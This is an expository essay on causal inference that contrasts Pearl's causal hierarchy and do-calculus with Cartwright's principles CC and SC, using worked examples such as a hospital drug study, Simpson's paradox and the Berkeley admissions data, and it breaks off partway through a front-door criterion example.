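# Causal inference and interventions: Pearl's causal hierarchy, Cartwright's critique, and what learned predictors can tell us about acting

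## Seeing and doing: the basic ideas

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what causes what and predict what will happen if somebody changes something. It draws on statistics, computer science and philosophy. It starts from the difference between knowing that cases with X tend to have Y and knowing that making X happen will bring about Y. The first does not guarantee the second. When a barometer's needle falls, a storm often follows, so anyone who sees it fall has good reason to take a coat. But pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, because the needle has no effect on the weather. Low air pressure causes both the needle's fall and the storm.

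The first kind of knowledge is enough for someone deciding whether to take a coat. A doctor choosing a drug or a government choosing a school policy needs the second kind, because the choice itself changes the situation. But most records hold only the first kind. They show who took the drug and who recovered, under whatever arrangements were in force at the time.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has spent decades developing mathematics for getting from seeing to doing. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, for what the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Judea Pearl* describes as a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning. Pearl (2017), in *The Eight Pillars of Causal Wisdom*, complained that until recently no scientist could write down a formula for the fact that mud does not cause rain. He wants a language in which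 people and machines can state such facts, combine them with data and compute answers. He told the BBVA Foundation that the conclusion is then provably correct if the assumptions are correct.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science at Durham University and the University of California, San Diego, argues that the assumptions behind causal conclusions hold in some systems and fail in others, so anyone who means to act has to check them for the place in question. According to Durham University's *Staff profile*, she specialised in physics for the first half of her career before turning to the social sciences, especially economics, and to the evidence behind public policy. *Causal Processes and Their Warrant* (Cartwright, Munro and Pemberton, 2026) says evaluators should ask whether a policy will work in a particular place, as well as whether it works in general. One of its cases is a child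 protection agency that adopts a new way of working. An evaluator should look in the agency's case files for signs that staff actually use it. If there are none, the policy may have failed at the first step towards making children safer, however well the same method worked elsewhere.

Pearl and Cartwright agree that nobody can draw a causal conclusion from data without making some causal assumption. The slogan for this, "no causes in, no causes out", is usually credited to Cartwright's 1989 book on capacities. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), a chapter written in Pearl's honour, proves a result about his theory and uses her slogan as its informal name. Pearl and Cartwright disagree about the assumptions themselves and how far anyone may rely on them.

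### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) gives everyday examples of each.

- **Association:** What does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- **Intervention:** If I take aspirin, will my headache go?
- **Counterfactual:** My headache has gone. Was it the aspirin that stopped it?

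An association is a statistical relation between observed variables. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside the system. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. For example, if a person took aspirin and their headache stopped, we can ask what would have happened to that person without the aspirin.

Someone who can answer questions at a higher level can also answer those at lower levels, but not the reverse. Pearl gives the example of a shop manager who wonders what will happen if she doubles a price. Her sales records may well include periods when the price was that high. But perhaps it was high because a rival had run out of stock and customers had nowhere else to go. Unless she can recreate those conditions, the old sales figures are a poor guide to what customers will do when she simply raises the price.

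### Conditional probability and predictors

Questions of association are questions about conditional probability. The conditional probability of y given x, written P(y|x), is the probability that Y has the value y among the cases in which X has the value x. To compute it from records, keep only the cases with X = x and find the share of them that have Y = y. As a formula:

P(y|x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

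where P(x, y) is the probability that both hold. The operation is one of selection. It picks out some cases and leaves everything in them as it was.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone rolls two dice and reveals only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. Six of the 36 equally likely rolls are doubles, so the probability of a zero difference is 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. Suppose instead that the announcer decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The probability of a zero difference is then 1/6 again, because the announcement does not affect the dice. A player can therefore infer the difference from an honest report of 2, but cannot change it by making the announcer say 2.

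A predictor is a function learned from past data that estimates an outcome from observed features. Examples include a credit score and a program that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack. Such a function usually approximates a conditional probability or a conditional average. A predictor trained on honest rounds of the dice game would assign a probability of 1 to a zero difference whenever the reported sum was 2, and it would always be right until the announcer began to cheat.

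Pearl wrote in 2019 that answering questions of association was the hallmark of machine learning at the time. Bareinboim and colleagues place learning from a fixed set of examples at the first level of the hierarchy and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the results, at the second.

### Confounders, graphs and trials

The air pressure in the barometer case is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the supposed cause and the effect. A confounder creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. *Chapter 1: A Definition of Causal Effect*, from UC Davis course notes, gives an everyday example. Children who took antibiotics yesterday are not at the park today. Parents know that an infection explains both the antibiotics and the absence, so they don't withhold the medicine to get their children playing again.

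Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, points out that epidemiologists all learn this simple definition of a confounder but disagree widely in practice about which variables to control for. Part of the difficulty is that the definition is itself causal. Data can show that age is associated with both taking a drug and having a disease, but we need outside knowledge to say that age is a cause of either.

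A causal graph is a way of writing that knowledge down. It is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The American biologist Sewall Wright drew the first ones in the 1920s, and Pearl dates the whole field from them. Take one of Pearl's small examples, with a drug X, recovery Y and the patient's gender Z. The graph has three arrows:

Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y

Gender affects who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug may affect recovery. The missing arrows matter more than the ones present, because a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one that might be nil. There is no arrow from the drug to gender, or from recovery to the drug. There is also no other variable with arrows into both the drug and recovery, which means assuming that gender is the only confounder.

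Data could contradict some graphs but not this one, as Pearl notes, because an arrow joins every pair of variables. The figures on X, Y and Z could look exactly the same if some unmeasured trait also affected both drug-taking and recovery, so anyone who uses the graph is relying on what they know about drugs and patients.

A randomised trial avoids much of this problem by assigning the treatment by chance, for example with a coin flip. UC Davis' *Chapter 2* (2026), which like the notes on antibiotics follows a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, has Zeus flip a fair coin for each of 20 members of his family to decide who gets a heart transplant. Outside a trial, the sickest people might be the most likely to get a new heart, which would make sickness a confounder. The coin flip is unrelated to how sick anyone is, or to anything else about them, measured or not.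 With only 20 people, one group can still be worse off than the other by chance, but with thousands the two groups are nearly alike in everything except the treatment, so a difference in how they fare is very probably caused by the treatment.

Trials are often impractical and sometimes unethical, so researchers use observational studies instead, in which they record who received a treatment but don't assign it. The results can be badly wrong. Paul Rosenbaum's *Observation and Experiment* describes how opinion about hormone replacement therapy reversed when a randomised trial contradicted a series of earlier observational studies.

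### Structural causal models

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which. It leaves open how, and by how much. A structural causal model fills that in, and in Pearl's theory it is the object from which everything else follows. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by four components:

- a set U of outside factors, whose values come from beyond the model;
- a set V of inside variables, whose values the model accounts for;
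- one function for each inside variable, which produces its value from its direct causes and some of the outside factors;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the outside factors.

For an inside variable V with direct causes pa (short for "parents") and outside factors u, the equation has the form

v ← f(pa, u)

Pearl addresses the problem of mud and rain by using an arrow in place of the usual equals sign. An ordinary equation can be read in both directions, so if mud equals twice the rain, then rain equals half the mud. The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left. Rain appears in the equation for mud but not the other way round, so adding mud will not change the rain.

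All the randomness in such a model comes from the outside factors. Once their values are set, the equations determine everything else. In the dice game, for example, the outside factors are the two dice, U₁ and U₂, each of which shows any number from one to six with probability 1/6. The equations are X ← U₁ + U₂ and Y ← U₁ − U₂. Neither X nor Y appears in the other's equation, so all the association between them comes from the dice, which are common causes of both.

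Two points about the definition matter for the dispute with Cartwright. First, it assumes that each function stays the same unless someone intervenes on it, and that intervening on one leaves the others unchanged. Cartwright's 2001 paper *Modularity: It Can – and Generally Does – Fail* disputes this assumption. Second, people almost never have the full model. Bareinboim and colleagues consider it nearly futile to hope to write one down in many practical settings, especially those involving people, and most of the theory deals with what follows from partial knowledge, such as a graph. An invented case is useful because its inventor knows the full model and can compare an observer's conclusions with the truth.

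### A drug, a symptom and a hidden resistance

Bareinboim and colleagues supply such a case. It concerns a population of patients who all have the same disease.

A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Of these, 95% have high blood pressure, a symptom that none of the other patients have. Doctors can see the symptom but not the resistance, and they give a drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

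In the definition's terms, the inside variables are the symptom, the treatment and survival, each with its own equation. The outside factors are the resistance and three other sources of chance, which determine whether a resistant patient shows the symptom, whether the doctor follows the usual practice, and how an untreated patient fares. The causal graph has arrows from resistance to symptom, from symptom to treatment, from treatment to survival, and directly from resistance to survival.

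It helps to count heads. Among 100,000 patients, 25,000 are resistant, and 23,750 of those have the symptom. Doctors treat 21,375 of the patients with the symptom, and 125 of the 1,250 resistant patients without it. The same reckoning for everyone else gives these numbers:

| | Treated | Of these, survive | Untreated | Of these, survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistant | 21,500 | 21,500 | 3,500 | 2,450 |
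| Not resistant | 7,500 | 0 | 67,500 | 20,250 |
| All patients | 29,000 | 21,500 | 71,000 | 22,700 |

An observer with access to the hospital's records sees only the bottom row, and can split it by symptom but not by resistance. Doctors treated 29% of the patients. Of the treated, 74% survived (21,500 out of 29,000). Of the untreated, 32% did (22,700 out of 71,000). Written as conditional probabilities:

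P(survival | treated) = 0.74
P(survival | untreated) = 0.32

These figures contain no errors, and the sample is large enough that chance is not a serious worry. A predictor trained on the records would give a patient who had received the drug a 74% chance of survival, and this prediction would stay accurate as long as the doctors kept choosing which patients to treat in the same way.

But resistance is a confounder. It improves a patient's chances and, through the symptom, also makes treatment far more likely. About 74% of the treated patients are resistant, compared with 5% of the untreated, so the two groups differed greatly before treatment. Suppose a health official who has seen only the survival rates proposes giving the drug to every patient, with or without the symptom. Should the hospital do it?

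## Association: why correlations cannot tell good strategies from bad

The health official's rule is to get an outcome by doing whatever tends to go with it. Cartwright (1979) argued in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* that neither this rule nor any other built from statistics alone can separate actions that work from actions that don't.

In *How To Do Things With Causes*, Cartwright (2009) began with a letter from TIAA-CREF, a company that sells insurance to college teachers. The company admitted that owning one of its policies would not make her live longer, but its policyholders did live longer, on average, than people insured by companies that serve the general public. She explained that professors tend to have healthy habits and good basic health, and that the policy adds nothing to either.

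In the same 2009 lecture she set out her old argument as three premises and a conclusion. In plainer words, they are:

1. Some associations are a better guide than others to whether a strategy will work.
2. What matters is whether the goal is more likely with the strategy than without it among cases that are otherwise alike.
3. "Otherwise alike" has to mean alike in all the other causes of the goal, and in nothing else.

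The conclusion is that the difference between good and bad strategies depends on what causes what, and not on associations alone.

The first premise is that whether a strategy is effective is a matter of fact. French canal-builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets did nothing. As Cartwright says, this was true whatever the French believed or wanted, and whatever the oil cost. Bertrand Russell had argued that science contains only laws of association, which describe how often things occur together, and that we can't derive causal principles from them. Cartwright agreed that we can't, but thought we need causal laws anyway, because without them nothing would make spraying oil a better strategy than burying blankets.

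### Smokers who exercise

Under the second premise, we have to compare like with like. Cartwright shows that a cause C can fail to make its effect E more likely overall, so checking whether P(E|C) is greater than P(E) is not a reliable test of causation. Smoking causes heart disease, and exercise helps to prevent it. If smokers exercise much more than other people, they may have less heart disease overall. The figures below are invented.

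| | Smokers | Of these, heart disease | Non-smokers | Of these, heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise | 900 | 90 (10%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Don't exercise | 100 | 40 (40%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

Smoking goes with more heart disease among people who exercise and among people who don't, but with less in the population as a whole. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when we combine the subgroups. There is no contradiction. Each figure in the bottom row is an average of the two above it, but the averages use different weights:

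Smokers: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%
Non-smokers: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

Most of the smokers are in the low-risk group and most of the non-smokers are in the high-risk group.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another example of a cause that makes its effect less likely. Someone picks a sample of either polonium or uranium at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The chance of a large number of clicks is 0.9 with the polonium and 0.1 with the uranium, so it is 0.5 before we know which was picked. Learning that it is the uranium lowers the chance to 0.1. But if the counter then clicks a lot, the uranium caused the clicks. The uranium lowers the probability only because its presence means that the stronger source is absent. Cartwright wrote that in all the counterexamples she knew, the cause was correlated with another causal factor that had a bigger effect.

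### The principles CC and SC

Her solution is to hold the other factors fixed. Cartwright calls the resulting principle CC:

C causes E if and only if P(E|C, Kⱼ) > P(E|Kⱼ) for every Kⱼ

Each Kⱼ is one complete combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E. With n such factors, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The cases within each combination are causally homogeneous, meaning that they don't differ in any other factor that causes or prevents E. In the invented population, exercise is the only other factor, so there are two combinations. Smokers have a higher rate of heart disease in both, so smoking counts as a cause of heart disease.

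CC makes an exception for factors that C causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of tar in the lungs. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, smokers will have no more cancer than non-smokers with the same amount of tar, so holding tar fixed would hide smoking's effect. Cartwright admitted that her exception was too broad, because it leaves out tar even in people who got it from something other than smoking.

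For decisions she proposed a second formula, SC. Let S be a strategy and G the goal:

S is an effective strategy for G if and only if Σⱼ P(G|S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ) > Σⱼ P(G|Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ)

The sum runs over every combination that might hold in the agent's situation. An agent who knows which combination she is in needs only the one term. To see what SC changes, compare its left-hand side with the ordinary conditional probability, broken up in the same way:

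P(G|S) = Σⱼ P(G|S, Kⱼ) P(Kⱼ|S)

The conditional probability and SC differ only in their weights. The conditional probability weights each combination by how common it is among people who already follow the strategy, while SC weights it by how common it is in the situation as a whole. The two are equal if the strategy is unrelated to the other causes, as it is when a coin flip decides who gets a treatment. Pearl's adjustment formula, which he derived differently, uses the same weighted average as SC.

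In the invented population, 55% of people exercise. Among smokers, the risk of heart disease is 10% for those who exercise and 40% for those who don't. If everyone smoked and exercise habits stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 40%, or 23.5%, compared with the current 19%. So smoking is a bad way to avoid heart disease, even though smokers have less of it.

We can also use SC to answer the question about the hospital. If every patient took the drug, only the resistant 25% would survive, compared with 44% under the doctors' current practice. So the hospital should reject the official's proposal, even though 74% of the patients who took the drug survived. But this calculation uses the patients' resistance, which isn't in the hospital's records. SC gives the right answer only if we know which factors to hold fixed and have figures for them.

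### All the causes and nothing else

The third premise specifies which factors to hold fixed. If we leave out exercise, smoking appears to protect against heart disease. In practice, the list can be shorter than "all the causes". Papineau (2025) notes in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that researchers only need to account for common causes. If smokers and non-smokers eat equally well, for example, researchers can leave out diet.

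Holding too much fixed is also a mistake. If a third variable is correlated with both C and E in the right way, holding it fixed can reverse the association between them, even if it has no effect on E. Cartwright illustrates this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

In autumn 1973 Berkeley admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. (Cartwright's paper has the sexes the wrong way round.) The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked at the departments one by one and found that the gap largely disappeared. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments, taken from a statistics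 textbook:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If we weight each department by its total number of applicants, as the University of Pennsylvania does, the admission rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. SC uses this kind of average.

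If the gap had disappeared when someone divided the applicants by how well they could roller-skate, Cartwright says this would be no defence. We know that applying to an oversubscribed department tends to get people rejected, and we have no reason to think that skating ability does. The numbers could be the same in both cases, so we accept one division and reject the other because of what we already believe about causes.

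Cartwright argues that correlations like the one with skating can pass any statistical test we would reasonably set, and can hold up over time and in new random samples. Someone might still call them flukes of limited data, on the grounds that an irrelevant factor would make no difference in the true probabilities. That person would need a way to pick out the false correlations, and Cartwright doubts this can be done without appealing to causes.

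The Berkeley case fits Cartwright's condition CC less neatly than her use of it suggests. CC says not to hold fixed any factor that the supposed cause brings about, and an applicant's sex influenced which department they chose. Holding department fixed answers a narrower question, whether the departments treated men and women differently once they had applied. Women could still have been worse off for other reasons. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes Bickel and his colleagues' view that upbringing and education pushed women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

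Even the narrower question is hard to answer. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that something unrecorded, such as the state an applicant lived in, might affect both their choice of department and their chance of getting in. Preparation could have the same effect. If the women applying to a department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of bias. Bhadane and colleagues worked out which patterns in the data would prove bias even if there were such hidden factors. They then drew a million sets of probabilities from the range that the figures for the six departments make plausible, and none showed such a pattern. The figures are therefore compatible with both fair treatment and bias, and the paper calls the question "undecidable" from the data.

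### Two worlds with the same statistics

Cartwright concludes that two worlds could have all the same laws of association and different causal laws. The insurance letter can be turned into an example. Imagine a very simple world with three variables: whether people have healthy habits (h), whether they own a policy (p) and whether they live long (l). Healthy people are more likely to buy the policy and more likely to live long, and the policy does nothing. In another world the company coaches its customers, so that buying a policy leads to healthy habits, which lead to a long life. The graphs are:

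First world: p ← h → l
Second world: p → h → l

The probability of any combination of the three is P(h) P(p|h) P(l|h) in the first world and P(p) P(h|p) P(l|h) in the second. These can be equal, because P(h) P(p|h) and P(p) P(h|p) are two ways of writing the probability of h and p together. A statistician with unlimited data on the three variables could then not tell which world she was in, even though buying a policy would lengthen your life only in the second.

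Dates might help, since in the second world people buy the policy before their habits improve, but using them requires the causal assumption that causes come before their effects. This is why Cartwright says "no causes in, no causes out". Without causal premises, no amount of data can support a causal conclusion.

The slogan is consistent with statistics telling us something about causes. Cartwright accepts that, given CC, some sets of probabilities fit only one set of causal laws. Some philosophers, once including Papineau, have hoped to go further and define causes by the pattern of correlations that would remain as we added more and more variables. Papineau now thinks this project fails, because two causal influences can cancel exactly and leave no correlation.

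### Objections and replies

CC is circular. It explains what it is for C to cause E, but we can apply it only if we already know the other causes of E. Cartwright agrees that this rules it out as a definition, and says she never meant it as one. CC still restricts what we can consistently believe. For example, someone who accepts the figures in the smoking table, and accepts that exercise is the only other factor, cannot deny that smoking causes heart disease. The circularity also supports her case against Russell, because if causes appear on both sides of the best available principle, nobody has reduced them to associations.

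That leaves the practical question of where the first piece of causal knowledge comes from, which a randomised trial partly answers. The experimenter doesn't need a list of the other causes of recovery, because she assigns the treatment by a coin flip that is unrelated to all of them. But she needs to know that the coin flip can affect recovery only through the treatment, so even a trial depends on some prior causal knowledge.

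The philosopher John Dupré objected to the word "every" in CC. He imagined a rare gene that makes its carriers less likely to get lung cancer if they smoke than if they don't. Under CC, finding a few such people would show that smoking does not cause lung cancer, which hardly anyone would accept. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Dupré calls the requirement he rejects "contextual unanimity". He proposes asking whether the cause raises the probability of the effect in a fair sample of the population, which means averaging over the backgrounds much as SC does.

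Cartwright had foreseen cases like this. Swallowing an acid poison can kill you and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do you no harm. She therefore stated the causal laws more precisely. Acid without alkali causes death, and so does alkali without acid. Likewise, smoking without the gene causes cancer. She denied that people could use this method to save any causal claim they liked by adding exceptions, because each exception has to name a real factor that itself satisfies CC.

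The philosopher Ellery Eells kept the requirement but applied it to particular populations. In his terms, smoking would be a "mixed cause" of cancer among people in general and a straightforward cause among those without the gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his dispute with Dupré as a disagreement about how to use the word "cause", since both agree on which factors make a difference.

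A drug's average effect can support a different decision than its effects on separate groups of patients, though. The hospital's drug is a mixed cause of survival, because it saves resistant patients and kills others. If every patient takes it, 25% survive, and if nobody does, 40% survive. Going by the average, the hospital should abandon the drug. But if doctors could identify the resistant patients and treat only them, 47.5% would survive, more than under either blanket policy or current practice. In Cartwright's theory, CC and SC together imply that introducing a cause of your goal is a good strategy in any situation. If we accept Dupré's objection and require a cause to work only on average, that no longer follows, and a patient who hears that a drug causes recovery still doesn't know whether it will help her.

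A different objection is that conditional probabilities are sufficient if we condition on enough facts. Cartwright knew her own job, health and habits. Among people like her in those respects, policyholders presumably live no longer than people without a policy, so she could have made the right choice from the conditional probability, without considering causes.

In this case it would, and SC itself contains only ordinary probabilities. But she would be right only because the facts she knew about herself happened to include the causes of a long life that go with owning a policy. The hospital official doesn't have the equivalent facts, since nobody has recorded resistance. Conditioning on everything we know isn't safe either, because that might include the tar in a smoker's lungs. We can't learn from the probabilities when to stop conditioning. Papineau grants that a plain correlation is good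 for predicting what will follow when somebody has acted. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, smoking would still predict cancer, but giving it up would protect nobody.

Cartwright herself made the most damaging objection to the 1979 argument. In her 2009 lecture she said that the conclusion was correct but that "my argument for it was no good". The fault lies in the second premise. CC tests whether C causes E by comparing cases in which everything else is the same, but someone who acts to bring about E usually changes other things as well. A campaign against smoking, for instance, might lead people to exercise less if they had been exercising to make up for their cigarettes. The other factors would then no longer be as they were before the campaign, and the old probabilities might no longer hold. Cartwright added that acting on a cause can even break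 the causal law that made it look like a good strategy. So SC gives the right answer only if the action changes the supposed cause and what follows from it, but nothing else.

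## Intervention: the do-operator and adjustment

Pearl includes this condition in his definition of an intervention. Intervening on X in a structural causal model means replacing the equation that produces X with a constant. The other equations and the distribution of the outside factors stay the same. Pearl writes this operation as do(x). P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model, which is the share of the whole population that would have Y = y if everyone had X = x.

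In the hospital, the equation for treatment describes what the doctors do. They treat most patients who have the symptom and few who don't. The health official's plan replaces that equation with a constant:

Before: treatment ← the doctor's decision, based on the symptom and chance
After: treatment ← 1

The equations for the symptom and for survival don't change. Since a quarter of the patients are resistant, Bareinboim and colleagues get the survival rates we have already met:

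P(survival | do(treated)) = 0.25
P(survival | do(untreated)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

Treating everyone lowers survival by 15 percentage points compared with treating no one, although in the records the survival rate is 42 points higher among treated patients than untreated ones. On the causal graph, the intervention removes the arrows into treatment and keeps the arrows out of it. Without the arrow from symptom to treatment, resistance is unrelated to who takes the drug.

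Cartwright objects that an action rarely changes only one mechanism. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, replies that anyone who expects side effects should ask about the whole policy, including every equation it alters, not just do(x).

### Forerunners

The idea behind the do-operator is older than its notation. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo considered a government holding national income at a fixed level. He kept his equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the income equation, adding government spending that adjusts to keep income constant. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this to "wiping out" the equation. Pearl credits the step from equations to graphs to Peter Spirtes's 1991 lecture in Uppsala, which included a slide showing how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable.

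According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, Robins published a general formula for the effects of interventions in 1986, with his own notation for setting a variable to a value, and Spirtes and Pearl later rediscovered it independently.

A dispute from 1992 shows why the do-operator is useful. Economists often write equations such as y = ax + ε, where ε stands for everything else that affects y. The economist Arthur Goldberger took ax to be the expected value of Y if somebody fixed x. The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that it couldn't mean this, because ax differs from the average of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. Pearl thinks both were right, because Goldberger meant E(Y|do(x)) and Wermuth meant E(Y|x), where E stands for the average, but they had no agreed way to write the difference.

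### When observation is enough

Sometimes there is no difference. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, works through a chain, Z → X → Y, in which the outside factors for the three variables are unrelated to each other. The value of Y comes from an equation f(x, u), where u stands for the outside factors that affect Y. If we set X to x for everyone, the average of Y is the average of f(x, u) over the whole population. If we only pick out the people who already have X = x, it is the average of f(x, u) over those people. Since u is unrelated to X, both groups have the same mix of u, and the two averages are equal:

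E(Y | do(x)) = E(Y | x)

In a randomised trial, the coin flip guarantees this. In the hospital's records the equality fails because of resistance.

### The back-door criterion

The hospital hasn't recorded resistance, but it can still work out the drug's effect from its records, because it has recorded the symptom. To see why, look at the paths in the causal graph. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. There are two between treatment and survival:

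treatment → survival
treatment ← symptom ← resistance → survival

The direct path carries the drug's effect. Pearl calls the longer path a back-door path because it starts with an arrow into treatment. This path creates an association between treatment and survival that the drug does not cause.

We can block a path by holding fixed a variable along it, unless the arrows on both sides point into that variable. Such a variable is called a collider. A path with a collider is already blocked, and holding fixed the collider or anything it affects can open the path.

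Pearl's back-door criterion uses these ideas to say which variables are enough to adjust for. A set of variables Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if:

- X does not affect any variable in Z;
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect is then given by the adjustment formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

The symptom meets both conditions. The drug doesn't affect it, and holding it fixed blocks the only back-door path. Here are the hospital's records for 100,000 patients, split by symptom:

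| | Patients | Treated | Of these, survive | Untreated | Of these, survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | 23,750 | 21,375 | 100% | 2,375 | 70% |
| No symptom | 76,250 | 7,625 | 1.64% | 68,625 | 30.66% |

The symptom occurs in 23.75% of patients, so the weights are 0.2375 and 0.7625. If everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be:

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.2375 + 0.0125 = 0.25

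If no one did, it would be:

0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.1663 + 0.2338 = 0.40

The figures are the same as before, but this calculation uses only the hospital's records. The raw survival rate of 74% among the treated is also a weighted average of 100% and 1.64%, with a weight of 0.74 on the 100% because 74% of the treated patients had the symptom.

The method works because the doctors see only the symptom, so within each row they in effect assign treatment by tossing a biased coin. Among patients without the symptom, 1.64% of both the treated and the untreated are resistant. The two groups therefore match on resistance, the one thing that matters, even though nobody has measured it.

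We don't need to understand the disease to choose the symptom as the variable to adjust for. Pearl shows that if the outside factors are unrelated to each other, adjusting for the direct causes of X is always enough. Here, that means finding out how the doctors decide on treatment.

The calculation also depends on the doctors having treated some patients in each row and left others untreated. If they had treated every patient with the symptom, the first row would contain no untreated patients, and we couldn't learn from the records how patients with the symptom fare without the drug. The assumption that every level of Z includes some treated and some untreated cases is called positivity.

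The weakest point is the graph. Suppose the doctors could also see which patients were close to death and gave them the drug as a last resort. Then the low survival rate among treated patients without the symptom might reflect how ill they were, and the drug might be harmless. The table would look the same, so we can rule this out only by knowing how the doctors choose.

### Comparison with Cartwright's formula

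Wang and colleagues trace the arithmetic of the adjustment formula to a work of 1844, and epidemiologists have long called it direct standardisation. Cartwright's SC uses the same weighted average, and both formulas leave out factors that lie between the cause and its effect, such as tar.

Cartwright and Pearl differ on what else to hold fixed. Cartwright would hold fixed all the other causes of the outcome and nothing else. By that standard, the hospital should hold resistance fixed and ignore the symptom, which affects survival only by influencing who gets the drug. Pearl's criterion allows holding either one fixed, so someone who has the hospital's records but no test for resistance can still estimate the drug's effect on survival by using the symptom, which Cartwright's standard would rule out.

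Pearl's rule also lets us ignore any cause that is unrelated to who gets the treatment. But we have to draw the graph and defend every missing arrow. Both SC and the back-door criterion require knowledge that doesn't come from the data. SC requires a complete list of the causes of one outcome, while the back-door criterion requires a correct account of how the treatment came about and how that connects to the outcome.

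### How adjustment can create a false association

Adjusting for every recorded variable can introduce errors. Cartwright warned against it with her example of roller-skating, and Pearl's graphs show one way the errors arise.

If you toss two fair coins independently, knowing how one landed doesn't help you predict the other. Suppose somebody truthfully reports that at least one of them is tails. If the first coin is heads, the second must then be tails, but if the first is tails, the second is equally likely to be either. The report is a common effect of the two coins, and once we condition on it they are associated, though neither affects the other. This is known as Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 paper by Joseph Berkson.

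The same thing can spoil a randomised trial. Imagine a drug that relieves pain but has no effect on survival. A coin flip assigns it to half of 400 patients. Half the patients in each group are robust, and 80% of them survive the year, compared with 40% of the frail. Everyone comes to a follow-up appointment except the frail patients who didn't get the drug, who are in too much pain to travel.

| | Treated | Of these, survive | Untreated | Of these, survive |
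| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Patients at the follow-up | 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

A researcher who studies only patients who attend the follow-up will conclude that the drug kills people. Attendance is a common effect of the drug and robustness, and all the untreated patients who attend are robust. The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for attendance because the drug affects it.

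Variables that come before the treatment can cause the same problem. One of Pearl's graphs has five variables, to which we can give invented labels. Blood pressure affects both who gets a treatment and who recovers, so we have to adjust for it. But poverty and an inherited trait both raise blood pressure. Poverty also makes people less likely to get the treatment, and the trait makes them less likely to recover. This gives a path with a collider in the middle:

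treatment ← poverty → blood pressure ← trait → recovery

Among patients with high blood pressure, those who aren't poor are more likely to have the trait, since something other than poverty must have raised their blood pressure. They are also more likely to get the treatment. So if we adjust for blood pressure alone, the treatment will look worse than it is. We can fix this by also adjusting for either poverty or the trait, so a researcher who knows patients' incomes doesn't have to test for the trait.

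### The front-door criterion

Sometimes no recorded variable blocks the back-door paths, but we can still work out the effect from what happens in between. Take smoking, tar and cancer again, and suppose that an unmeasured gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the gene affects tar only through smoking:

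smoking → tar → cancer
smoking ← gene → cancer

In an invented population, half of the people smoke. Tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The rates of cancer are:

| | Tar | No tar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smokers | 7% | 5% |
| Non-smokers | 4% | 2% |

Overall, 6.8% of smokers and 2.2% of non-smokers get cancer, but some of that gap comes from the gene. We can find smoking's own contribution in two steps.

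The first step is to find the effect of smoking on tar. No back-door path between them is open, so observational data are enough to identify this effect. Smoking raises the chance of tar from 10% to 90%.

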